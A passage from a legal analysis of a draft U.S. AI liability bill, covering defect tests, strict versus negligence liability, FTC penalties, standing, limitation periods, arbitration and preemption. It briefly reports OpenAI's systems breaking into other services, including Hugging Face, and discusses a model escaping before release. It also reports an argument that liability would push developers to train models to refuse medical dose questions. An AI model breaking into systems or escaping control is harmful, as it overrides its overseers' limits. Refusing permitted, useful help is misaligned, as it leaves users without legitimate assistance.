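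A court could also limit the strict claim to manufacturing defects, such as a corrupted copy of the app. This would avoid the overlap with careless design, but the claim would then rarely apply to software, and the word "design" in (d)(1) would be hard to explain.

Warnings raise the same problem. If a claimant calls a missing warning a "defective condition" instead of a careless omission, Title VII does not expressly require her to prove that the risk was foreseeable, so the developer could be liable for a danger nobody could have known about. The official comments to section 402A limited warnings to dangers the seller knew or should have known about, and a developer would ask the court to apply the same limit.

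The girl's lawyer has the better reading of the text. But the judge must still define "defective" for the jury, and could reintroduce the alternative design in that definition.

### Two tests for a defect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it falls short of what ordinary buyers expect of it in normal or foreseeable use, according to FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*. The girl would almost certainly win under this test because no parent expects an app for children's medicines to recommend an adult's dose. The jury would not need an engineer's testimony to know that.

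The test works less well when people don't know what to expect. If a mother describes a rash that could be any of six illnesses and the app suggests the wrong one, it is hard to say whether the app fell short of an ordinary user's expectations. Expectations also depend on marketing and experience. A company could lower them by filling its app with disclaimers, and a product everyone knows is dangerous might pass. Henderson and Twerski conclude in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that the test cannot work on its own for design cases.

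The risk-utility test instead depends on whether a design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under a California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's costs and disadvantages would have been. Evidence of an alternative design is therefore important in California but not always required. Once the claimant proves that the design was a substantial factor in her harm, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

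In New Jersey, the claimant bears the usual burden of proof. Under the model jury charge from New Jersey Courts, she must show that the designer left out an alternative that was "practical, feasible, and safer overall". Title VII would probably be closer to New Jersey's rule, because section 711(a) makes the claimant prove every ground. California's reversal of the burden would be hard to reconcile with that text.

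The claimant can argue from history for the consumer-expectations test. The official comments to section 402A defined "unreasonably dangerous" by what an ordinary consumer would contemplate, and courts often presume that Congress adopts a legal phrase with its established meaning. The developer would answer that the meaning had changed by 2026. Henderson and Twerski found that requiring an alternative design had become the majority position in American courts.

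California may offer a sensible compromise. Its courts let jurors rely on consumer expectations when everyday experience is enough to judge the product, and use the risk-utility test when the question is technical. Under that approach, the girl with the wrong dose could win without showing an alternative design, but the mother with the misdiagnosed rash would have to argue about risks and benefits. Federal courts might well adopt a similar rule for Title VII, since it would give the strict claim a purpose without making every wrong answer a defect.

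On this approach, the strict-liability claim would remove the need to prove negligence only for obvious failures. Ramakrishnan regards the consumer-expectations test as arguably the only strict test for designs. Even under that test, the failures that disappoint consumers are often so obvious that a jury could infer negligence from them.

The overlap can also hurt claimants. In *Lambert v. General Motors*, a California appeals court held that jurors who found the Chevrolet Blazer's design was not defective could not also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. A developer that won on the strict-liability claim would cite *Lambert* to defeat the negligent-design claim.

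Ramakrishnan also worries that product tests draw jurors' attention away from what a company did. Suppose the medicine app flags dangerous conversations for employees to review, and the employees ignore the flags. The software works as intended, so a claimant may have no better design to propose. Title VII's broad definition of "design" partly addresses this concern, but it does not mention employees who monitor the system after release. A claimant could therefore struggle to fit the employees' carelessness into either claim.

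### What a $3 million safeguard costs under each rule

The choice of rule also affects how companies behave before anyone is hurt. Suppose the medicine app's mistakes cause an average of $10 million of harm a year. A program that checks each dose against a pharmacy database would cost $3 million a year and reduce the harm to $4 million. The program is worth having because it prevents $6 million of harm for $3 million.

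A company that omits the checker is careless, so it pays for the harm under negligence. It pays under strict liability too. Each claimant can also prove causation, since the checker would have prevented six out of ten such injuries, which is more likely than not. If the company installs the checker, it has taken reasonable care, and the two rules give different results:

| | No checker | Checker installed |
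|---|---|---|
| Company's yearly cost under negligence | $10 million | $3 million |
| Company's yearly cost under strict liability | $10 million | $7 million |
| Families' uncompensated loss under negligence | $0 | $4 million |
| Families' uncompensated loss under strict liability | $0 | $0 |
| Total cost to everyone under either rule | $10 million | $7 million |

Both rules make the checker the cheaper choice for the company. The main difference is that injured families bear the remaining $4 million under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability.

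The table assumes the remaining mistakes count as defects. If a court applied the risk-utility test, it might find the app with the checker was not defective. The families would then bear the $4 million even though their claim was called strict liability. The economic case for strict liability therefore applies to Title VII only to the extent that courts read "defective" broadly.

#### Too much of a careful activity

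Suppose the company has installed the checker and is considering an advertising campaign that would increase use of the app by half. The campaign would bring in $1.5 million of extra profit and cause another $2 million of harm. Under negligence, the company would run the campaign because it would keep the profit while families bore the harm. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the $2 million, so it would not run the campaign.

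The economist Steven Shavell is the best-known advocate of this argument for strict liability. Negligence controls how carefully a company does something but usually not how much of it the company does. A court can ask whether a reasonable company would have checked the doses, but it would be much more reluctant to ask whether the company had too many customers.

But the campaign might have benefits that the company cannot charge for. If the additional users avoided $1 million of unnecessary doctor's visits, the campaign would create $2.5 million of value for $2 million of harm. It would then be worth running, but strict liability would still deter the company from running it. Ramakrishnan considers this a strong objection to strict liability for general-purpose AI models, since so much of their value may go to people other than their developers.

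Shavell proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy for the outside benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work for AI, because a general subsidy would not change how a model handles a particular risky question. If answering a question about doses might lead to a lawsuit and refusing has almost no downside for the developer, even a heavily subsidized developer would train its model to refuse. The government would have to subsidize specific kinds of answers, which seems hopelessly complicated.

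#### When courts cannot see how careful a company was

The example also assumes that a court can tell whether the company used reasonable care. Outsiders can usually find out whether an app has a dose checker, but not as easily whether its developer examined the training data properly. Suppose the $3 million precaution were hard to check in this way, and claimants could prove its absence only one time in four. A company that skipped it would expect to pay $2.5 million under negligence, so skipping it would save money. Under strict liability, a company that skipped it would still expect to pay the full $10 million, so it would take the precaution.

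The Future of Life Institute, in a central argument for its own strict-liability bill, says claimants should not have to prove negligence or a defect, because developers make their safety decisions inside their own laboratories. This argument only partly supports Title VII's strict-liability claim, which would still require claimants to prove a defect. A system that recommends adult doses for toddlers is easy to recognize as defective, but a slight tendency to recommend the wrong treatment could be almost as hard to prove as negligence.

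Strict liability also gives the company a reason to take precautions that courts don't know about. Suppose its engineers invented a $1 million improvement that cut the remaining harm from $4 million to $2 million. The company would save money by using it under strict liability, but not under negligence if courts were satisfied with the checker alone.

Negligence law could also help claimants when the evidence is hidden from them. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves outrageously, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, courts should let the jury infer that its developer was careless. Courts could go further and make the developer prove that it took care. Title VII already does part of this by allowing an inference from the accident.

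Strict liability may also make companies less willing to collect evidence about harm. Ramakrishnan compares hosting a model, which lets a company log what users do, with publishing its weights. After a cyberattack, victims may be unable to show that the attacker used the published model, so a developer has a reason to publish the weights even if hosting would be safer. Negligence, unlike strict liability, also gives the developer a reason not to publish, because a jury might find the riskier release careless.

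#### When the company cannot pay

The $10 million average might hide a rare disaster. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of an error that injures thousands of children and causes $1 billion of harm. The checker reduces that chance to 0.4 percent. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a smaller company has less to fear from the disaster:

| Company's assets | Strict liability: no checker | Strict liability: checker | Negligence: no checker | Negligence: checker |
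|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $7 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| $400 million | $4 million | $4.6 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| $200 million | $2 million | $3.8 million | $2 million | $3 million |

The company with $400 million installs the checker only under negligence, where doing so removes its liability altogether. Under strict liability, it could still go bankrupt with the checker installed, so much of the benefit goes to victims whom the company could never have repaid. The company with $200 million would not install the checker under either rule.

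Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to catastrophes. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it has no legal incentive to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it might survive by convincing a jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan adds that this possibility gives a company's lawyers an argument for more testing.

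This is a serious weakness of strict liability for the worst accidents, although the argument assumes that courts judge care accurately. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who supports strict liability, would address it by requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities and allowing punitive damages for risks too large to insure, according to a notice for one of his talks (Harvard College, 2026). Title VII does not require insurance. Under its rules, a deployer may have to stand in for an insolvent developer, which gives victims someone else to sue, but a clinic that licenses the medicine app usually cannot install the missing checker.

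### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

Some critics think that any requirement to prove a defect is too generous to the developers of the most powerful models. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares these developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous. Anyone who engages in them must pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were, and the injured person does not have to prove a defect.

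The difference matters most when a model does what its developer designed it to do. Suppose a powerful model helps a criminal attack a water system by finding flaws in the system's software, as it would for a security engineer. Under Title VII, the victims would have to show that this ability, or the lack of a safeguard, was a defect, whereas they could recover damages under Weil's approach without proving a defect.

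The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would enact this rule. It would apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than about 10^26 operations, and only to catastrophes such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, whereas Title VII sometimes holds them liable in the developer's place.

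Without a statute, courts might refuse to extend strict liability this far. Ramakrishnan notes that they have generally not applied the rule to sellers of dangerous products, such as guns, and that the 1998 Restatement's companion volume on physical harm excludes activities in common usage. More than a billion people now use chatbots. Weil could answer that building the most powerful models, unlike using them, is uncommon because very few companies do it. That answer will weaken as more companies catch up.

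Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence covers the decision to release a model. Weil argues that it covers only precautions, so victims have no claim if no available precaution could have prevented the danger. Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be careless. In 2014, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems right that a jury could apply the same principle to an extremely dangerous model. The harder case is a model whose release looked reasonable at the time but ended in disaster. Victims would bear that loss under negligence, but not under Weil's rule.

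Support for stricter rules has grown beyond law schools since OpenAI's systems broke into other companies' services in 2026. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro 2026) recounts that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The Hammurabi solution to AI* (Carroll 2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, offers the Babylonian king Hammurabi's strict liability as an example for regulating AI. Title VII's strict-liability claim depends on a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", so it may not reach a model that escapes before release. The model bill covers development and training as well as release.

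### Europe's answer

The European Union has chosen a rule closer to Title VII. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly counts software as a product and does not require proof of carelessness. It applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved that date one day earlier. Older products remain under the 1985 directive that the new one replaces.

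The directive defines "defective," which Title VII does not. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but what people are entitled to expect may differ from what they do expect, so a company could not necessarily lower the standard with disclaimers. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under the directive, a later, better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective, while Title VII leaves that point to the courts.

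| | Proof of carelessness | Proof of a defect | Harm covered | Dangers that nobody could have discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Required | Not required | Mainly physical injury and property damage | Usually no liability |
| Title VII's strict claim | Not required | Required, but undefined | Also financial, reputational and emotional harm | Liability, unless courts add a limit |
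| Future of Life Institute's bill | Not required | Not required | Catastrophes only | Liability, except for some open-weight releases |
| EU directive | Not required | Required and defined | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | The company has a defense |

The directive gives injured people more help with evidence than Title VII's strict claim does. If the girl who received an adult's dose lived in France, her lawyer could ask the court to presume a defect because the app had obviously malfunctioned. The court would also presume a defect if the company refused to disclose relevant evidence, or if a defect was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The company could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

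In return, the company gets a defense that Title VII does not provide: it avoids liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. For a hosted app, the relevant knowledge can include anything known while the company controlled the app, so a problem that researchers discovered after the release could still count against the company. The company also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the release if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

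The directive is narrower than Title VII in other ways. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model's weights would not be liable under it. It also covers psychological harm only if the damage is medically recognized. It does not compensate for purely financial or reputational losses, so in Europe the apartment applicant with the invented arson conviction would need to sue under some other law.

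## Bringing a case and what it could recover

The girl who received an adult's dose of acetaminophen could sue the app's developer under Title VII but not under Title I, which gives users no express right to sue. Federal courts can sometimes infer such a right, but since 2001 the Supreme Court has required evidence that Congress meant to create one. Section 101(c) of the draft suggests otherwise, because it lists who may enforce the duty and omits users.

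| | Chatbot duty (section 101) | Products-liability title (section 731) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The FTC and state attorneys general | The U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals or their legal representatives, and classes of individuals |
| Whom they can sue | Chatbot developers, although the clause on state suits names a "covered platform" | Developers and deployers of any AI system |
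| Court | Federal, or state court if a state sues | Federal |
| Civil penalties | Up to $53,088 per violation, in FTC cases | Only in cases by the U.S. attorney general, with no amount given |
| Money for injured people | Only through a government's lawsuit | Through their own lawsuit or a government's |
| Deadline | None in Title I, so general federal limits apply | Four years from discovery, with extensions |

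Access to federal court matters most for small losses. Someone who sues a company from another state under state law needs a claim of more than $75,000 to get into federal court. A claim under a federal statute has no such minimum, so the user whose AI tax program led to a $9,000 penalty could sue in federal court.

### The price of one violation

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It orders the company to stop and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. The main exception is when a company breaks an FTC rule. Section 101(c) treats every violation of Title I as a violation of such a rule, so a chatbot developer could face penalties for its first breach. The same wording lets the FTC seek refunds and damages for users, which the Supreme Court made much harder in ordinary cases in 2021.

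Congress used this device in the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on subscriptions and other online sales. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists the act among the rules that the FTC enforces with penalties. The FTC used the act against Amazon over Prime memberships, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports a settlement with a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

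The current maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation (Code of Federal Regulations, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). Agencies normally raise such penalties for inflation every January. The White House budget director canceled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had left officials without the price data they needed (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

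Title I does not specify what counts as one violation. Suppose a companion app's developer carelessly releases an update that stops the app from naming a crisis line, and takes 30 days to fix the problem. During that time, 2,000 suicidal users have 9,000 conversations with the app and receive 40,000 replies that should have named the line.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
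|---|---|---|
| The update | 1 | $53,088 |
| Each day until the fix | 30 | $1.6 million |
| Each user | 2,000 | $106 million |
| Each conversation | 9,000 | $478 million |
| Each reply | 40,000 | $2.1 billion |

The developer would argue that it made one careless decision. The FTC would answer that the duty exists to protect users, so the developer breached it once for each user. The FTC Act supports counting each day of a continuing failure to comply with a rule as a separate violation, and this update fits that description fairly well. But courts have also counted individual messages. In 1981, a federal appeals court held that each of about 18 million mailings by Reader's Digest violated an FTC order, and it upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, or roughly ten cents a mailing.

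That case is a good guide to how the maximum works in practice. A judge has to consider how culpable the company was, its past conduct, its ability to pay and the effect on its business, so a startup would not owe $2.1 billion just because the maximum comes to that much. A high violation count mainly strengthens the FTC's position in settlement talks.

The FTC must also show that the company knew its conduct broke the rule, or that the circumstances made this fairly obvious. That is difficult when the only rule is to take reasonable care. Until the FTC writes its minimum safeguards, a developer could plausibly claim it did not know that reasonable care required, for example, a break reminder every three hours. Penalties would therefore depend heavily on those safeguards, and the draft sets no deadline for writing them.

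Title II states its penalties much more clearly. It sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its rules on reporting AI-related layoffs, almost 19 times the maximum for a single breach of the chatbot duty.

### The FTC's resources and independence

The FTC would take on the chatbot duty with a reduced budget. Congress gave it $383.6 million for fiscal 2026, about 10 percent less than the year before. Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* puts the agency's approved staff for 2026 at 1,100. The FTC has duties under more than 80 laws, and the 583 consumer-protection posts in its 2027 request would also have to cover robocalls, scams and intimate deepfakes. Title I adds no funding. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed a bigger budget to pay for expensive lawsuits and to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals,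 so an increase might do little for chatbot cases.

The FTC can still bring large cases. It has sued Uber, Amazon, Live Nation and Dollar General during the tenure of its current consumer-protection chief, Chris Mufarrige, according to *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026). The agency could probably handle a few cases against big chatbot companies, but it could not supervise every startup and student covered by the duty.

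The FTC has lost most of its independence. Congress gave it five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired both Democrats in 2025 without citing any of these reasons. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on removal was unconstitutional, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) explains. The vote was 6–3. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's conclusion that the FTC "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive". Trump has nominated Mufarrige to a vacant seat. If confirmed, he would be the third Republican on a commission with no Democrats.

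The ruling may have changed less than it seems. The law firm Weil points out in *Same as the Old Boss* that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's agenda. But that influence has become very open. In its budget request, the FTC asks for money to "effectively pursue President Trump's agenda". Days after the ruling, it voted 2–0 to propose an AI policy statement that Trump had ordered. The statement warned that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, found that the statement closely tracks the administration's broader AI agenda.

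A duty as vague as reasonable care gives a politically controlled agency a lot of room to choose its targets. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, worries about such agencies favoring some AI companies as well as punishing others. One example is a June Commerce Department order that in practice made Anthropic cut off access to two of its models. Title I does not provide for independent auditors, whereas Wilf-Townsend would have them do much of the routine work of checking AI companies, with a federal agency overseeing them.

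The FTC may still enforce the chatbot duty strongly under presidential control, at least when the users are children. It lists protecting children online among the president's priorities, which gives it a political reason to act. It may give less attention to adults who develop delusions.

### State lawsuits over chatbots

State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and they could sue under Title I if the FTC did nothing. A state would normally have to send the FTC its complaint before filing. The FTC could then join the case, move it to federal court and appeal the result.

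While an FTC case is pending, no state may start its own case against the same defendant for the same violation, though states that have already sued may continue. The FTC could therefore protect a company by filing a mild case, which would block new state cases until it ended.

A state would also have to establish what "covered platform" means, because the draft doesn't define the term, which was apparently left over from the Kids Online Safety Act. If a court borrowed that bill's meaning, a state could perhaps sue Meta over a chatbot inside Instagram, but not the developer of a stand-alone companion app for adults. The state would answer that only chatbot developers owe the duty, so a platform that "has violated" it must be a chatbot developer. A court would probably agree, because otherwise the clause would have little effect. But arguing the point could delay any examination of the developer's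 safety testing by months. The FTC doesn't have this problem because it can pursue "any person" that violates Title I.

If the state wins damages, it must distribute them "in accordance with State law". Title I does not guarantee that the injured users receive the money.

### Businesses that cannot sue

The headings of sections 711 and 712 refer to liability for "harm to business or consumer". The draft defines a "claimant" as any person who brings a liability action, and its definition of "person" includes corporations. But a liability action is a lawsuit under section 731, which lists only attorneys general, individuals, their legal representatives and classes of individuals.

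The omission would probably keep businesses from suing. The definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately, which suggests that an individual is a human being. The Supreme Court read "individual" that way in 2012, when it held that only human beings can be sued under a federal law on torture. So the collector whose wine spoiled in the warehouse could sue for his $10 million, but a restaurant company that stored the same wine there could not. An attorney general could not easily recover the restaurant's loss either, because section 731 allows damages "on behalf of individuals".

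The restaurant company could reply that this makes the word "business" in the headings meaningless. It could also cite the opening findings of the AI LEAD Act, which has an identical plaintiff list. Those findings state that AI products have harmed "businesses and individuals" and mention small businesses in particular, so that bill was almost certainly meant to give businesses a remedy. But courts rarely let a heading override a list, and Blackburn's draft leaves the findings out. Businesses would mostly have to rely on contracts and state law. Adding "corporation" to the list would fix the problem.

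A similar slip affects suits by attorneys general. Under section 711, the developer's carelessness must have caused harm "to the claimant", and the claimant is whoever brings the action. If Tennessee's attorney general sued over the girl's liver failure, the developer could object that the attorney general was not harmed. A court would almost certainly reject this objection, since section 731 expressly lets officials seek damages for other people.

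### Damages, penalties and fees

A successful claimant could recover "damages, restitution, or other compensation". For the girl, that would include medical bills, future care and pain. She could also ask for an injunction, such as an order to install a dose checker. But federal courts grant injunctions only to people likely to be harmed again, and her father has presumably deleted the app. An attorney general would have a better chance of getting the order.

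Title VII does not mention punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The developer would argue that the phrase "other compensation" shows Congress meant only damages that compensate. The girl's lawyer would answer that punitive damages are a traditional part of tort law, and that in 1983 the Supreme Court allowed them under a civil-rights statute that did not mention them either. Both arguments are reasonable. The answer matters because the threat of punitive damages gives a company one reason not to ignore a risk that rarely leads to a lawsuit.

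Title VII also does not cap damages, though many states do, particularly for pain and suffering. Tennessee's usual limit is $750,000, or $1 million for catastrophic injuries such as paralysis. If a jury awarded the girl $3 million for pain and suffering, a Tennessee court would normally have to reduce the award, while a federal court applying Title VII would have no cap to apply.

The U.S. attorney general can seek civil penalties, but Title VII sets neither an amount nor a maximum. Vought's memo reproduces the statutory definition of a civil monetary penalty used for inflation adjustments, which requires a specified amount or a maximum. A judge could choose a figure, but the developer would object that it had no fair notice of what it might owe. The judge might well decline to impose any penalty until Congress set an amount. The draft does include a figure elsewhere. Barnes & Thornburg note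 that developers that skip its mandatory federal evaluations could owe at least $1 million a day. The gap in Title VII comes directly from the AI LEAD Act.

Claimants can also recover reasonable attorney fees and litigation costs. In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyer, so the man with the $9,000 tax penalty would lose money if he spent $60,000 on lawyers and an expert. If the developer has to pay those costs when he wins, a lawyer might take the case. Title VII does not expressly limit fees to winners, but the Supreme Court has refused to read a vague fee provision as awarding fees to people who lose on every point.

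### When the user was partly at fault

Suppose an adult ignores two warnings from the medicine app, takes a double dose that it carelessly recommended, and suffers $500,000 of harm. State laws have various rules for reducing or barring his claim. Title VII has none, so a federal court would have to choose:

| Rule | User 20 percent at fault | User 60 percent at fault |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | $500,000 | $500,000 |
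| Reduction by the user's share | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| The same, but nothing if the user was mostly at fault | $400,000 | $0 |
| Nothing if the user was at fault at all | $0 | $0 |

The user would argue that Congress did not provide for reducing his damages, but that argument seems unlikely to succeed because courts usually assume that a new federal tort comes with ordinary tort defenses. Courts are also unlikely to bar recovery completely, because the strict-liability claim expressly covers foreseeable misuse and would lose much of its value if every mistake by a user defeated it. In maritime cases, where federal judges make many of the rules themselves, they already reduce damages by the injured person's share of the fault. They would probably do the same here, which would give the user $200,000 even if he was 60 percent at fault, while in most states he would get nothing.

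### Four years from discovery

A claimant has four years to sue under section 733. The period starts when she discovers both the harm and its cause, or should have discovered them by taking reasonable care. Tennessee usually gives an injured person only one year.

Starting the time limit at discovery is especially useful when the fault is hidden in software. Suppose an AI system misses a patient's tumor in 2028, her doctors find it in 2030, and a news report reveals the software's flaw in 2032. If she had no earlier reason to suspect the software, she could sue until 2036. Title VII also has no final cutoff, unlike Tennessee law, which usually bars suits filed more than ten years after a product's first sale. The FTC has less time under Title I, because the general five-year limit on federal penalties runs from the violation even if nobody knew about it.

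For children, the time limit for suing does not start to run until they turn 18. The girl was three when the app injured her, so she could sue until her 22nd birthday. The developer might by then have to defend a model it retired almost two decades earlier, so it has good reason to keep old versions and test results. Her parents' own claims, such as one for the loss of her companionship, would still expire four years after they learned what had happened.

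The time limit for suing also stops running for adults whose mental illness leaves them unable to understand or make decisions about their legal rights. If a chatbot made someone's delusions worse, that person might qualify, perhaps for as long as the delusions last.

Filing a complaint against "a developer or deployer" pauses the limitations period until final judgment. If a patient sues her clinic after three years and loses two years later, she still has a year to sue the software's developer. Read literally, the clause doesn't require that she filed the complaint herself, so one user's lawsuit could pause the period for everybody. Plaintiffs who file late would argue for that reading, but a court would probably limit the pause to cases about the same harm.

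### Arbitration and other contract terms

Many online services' terms require users to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. These terms often also ban class actions and cap what the company owes. Section 721 makes a term unenforceable if it "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability". It covers developers' contracts with deployers and the terms and conditions that developers and deployers set for users.

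A clause giving users six months to sue would clearly fail because it waives their right to sue within four years. A cap equal to one month's subscription would also fail because it is an unreasonable limit on liability for liver failure. The word "unreasonably" implies that some caps are acceptable, but Title VII gives no examples. A cap on liability for a small financial loss would be more likely to be upheld than one on liability for physical injury.

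Arbitration is the hardest question, because section 721 doesn't mention it. An arbitration clause seems to proscribe a forum, the court, and a class-action ban proscribes a procedure. But the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes most arbitration agreements enforceable, and the Supreme Court requires a clear command from Congress before it lets another federal statute override that law. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), customers relied on a consumer statute that referred to their "right to sue" and voided any waiver of their rights. The Court still sent them to arbitration, noting that Congress had restricted arbitration much more clearly in other statutes.

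Section 721 is stronger than the statute in *CompuCredit* because it protects forums and procedures as well as rights. A developer could answer that "forum" refers to clauses that require everyone to sue in, for example, San Francisco, which would give the word a purpose without affecting arbitration. The developer could also cite a 2022 law on sexual harassment, in which Congress expressly let people escape arbitration agreements they had signed before the dispute. The user's reading of section 721 is more natural, but the Supreme Court has ruled in favor of arbitration so often that the developer would probably win. The drafters could settle the matter by adding the word "arbitration".

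Section 721 may also prohibit too much, because it has no exception for agreements that people sign after they are hurt. It bars a developer from putting a waiver of rights in "a contract with a deployer", and every user is a deployer. An injured user who settles her case for $2 million signs such a contract, so on a literal reading she could take the money and sue again. Judges are unlikely to allow that, since developers would then have little reason to settle.

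If arbitration clauses survive, lawsuits by attorneys general would become more important. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing his employer for damages on his behalf, because the agency had never signed it. By the same logic, a state attorney general could sue in federal court under Title VII and recover damages for thousands of users who had each agreed to arbitrate individually.

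## State law, Section 230 and free speech as limits on a claim

A developer that cannot move a case into arbitration may still get some of it dismissed before trial. It could argue that federal law displaces the state claims, that Section 230 bars the suit, or that the First Amendment does. Under the draft, the first argument would usually fail. Section 230 would help for a limited time, mainly with content that other people wrote. The First Amendment could be a serious obstacle to claims about what a chatbot wrote.

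### Ordinary negligence suits in state law

Suppose the girl who received the adult dose of acetaminophen sues under Title VII and adds a negligence claim under Tennessee law. She can recover her losses only once, but the state claim is a useful backup if the court reads Title VII narrowly. The developer asks the judge to dismiss the state claim as preempted, meaning that federal law has displaced it.

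Section 734 of the draft displaces state law "only where State law conflicts with the provisions of this title". Section 1701, on page 290, overrides the rest of the draft and preserves any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". Negligence is common law, so the girl's state claim would almost certainly survive. Section 721 also implies that such claims continue, because it stops developers from using contracts to limit their liability under "applicable State law".

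The developer's best precedent is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier sued Honda because her 1987 Accord had no airbag. The federal car-safety statute preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court rejected her claim because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If the FTC let chatbot developers choose among several safeguards, a developer might argue that a state jury could not hold it liable for its choice. But Section 1701 protects common-law claims more strongly than the clause in *Geier*, which said only that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a company from common-law liability. Section 1701 states that nothing in the draft preempts common law.

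State law would also allow some claims that the draft does not cover. For example, the restaurant company whose wine spoiled in the warehouse probably cannot sue under Title VII, but it could still sue for negligence or breach of contract.

Users cannot enforce the chatbot duty themselves, but they might still benefit from it in a state negligence suit. If a developer omitted a crisis referral that the FTC required, an injured user could cite the violation in state court as evidence of negligence. The draft limits this tactic for the platform duty in section 412 by barring state attorneys general from basing a state-law case on a violation of that duty, but Title I has no such limit. The developer would object, as it would under Title VII, that Congress left enforcement to governments.

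### Stricter state laws on AI

A state statute aimed at AI is a harder case. Suppose Vermont made AI developers pay for every physical injury their systems cause, even without proof of carelessness or a defect. A developer would object that Title VII requires proof of carelessness, a defect or a broken promise.

Section 1701 probably does not protect the Vermont statute. Bullock (2025) explains in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* that "generally applicable" is supposed to describe laws that do not single out AI. California's law on transparency for the most powerful models would therefore probably fall outside it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is harder to classify, because it protects musicians' voices from unauthorized copying by any technology, but legislators passed it because of AI. Bullock found no court decisions that would help much in predicting how a judge would classify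 such a law, and expects courts to disagree.

The end of section 1701 is also confusing. After common law and "sectoral governance", it adds "including a law, regulation, or other provision" that "may address artificial intelligence". Fox Rothschild reads the section as sparing both laws that address AI and generally applicable laws. But the word "including" more naturally introduces examples of generally applicable laws, such as a consumer-protection statute with a paragraph on chatbots. The summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office supports this narrower reading, since it refers to "any generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence".

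Even if section 1701 does not protect the Vermont statute, section 734 displaces it only if it conflicts with Title VII. Courts find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The developer can comply with Title VII and also pay the damages that Vermont requires, so it would have to rely on the second kind of conflict. It would argue that Congress chose to require a defect as a compromise between injured people and industry, and that Vermont has undone the compromise.

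The AI LEAD Act's clause on stronger state protections would have defeated that argument, but Title VII omits it. Sections 441 and 505(e) of the draft preserve stronger state laws on children's online safety and on chatbots, so the developer could argue that the omission from Title VII was deliberate. The developer could also cite the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos" in the draft's full name.

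An injured Vermonter would rely on the word "only" in section 734. She could also cite *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Vermont jury's award against a drug company even though federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label. It also helps her that the draft omits the AI LEAD Act's findings. They described unpredictable liability as a danger to industry and a federal framework as a way to remove barriers to interstate commerce, which would have been good evidence that Congress wanted uniform rules. Vermont's statute would probably survive, but less certainly than under the 2025 bill.

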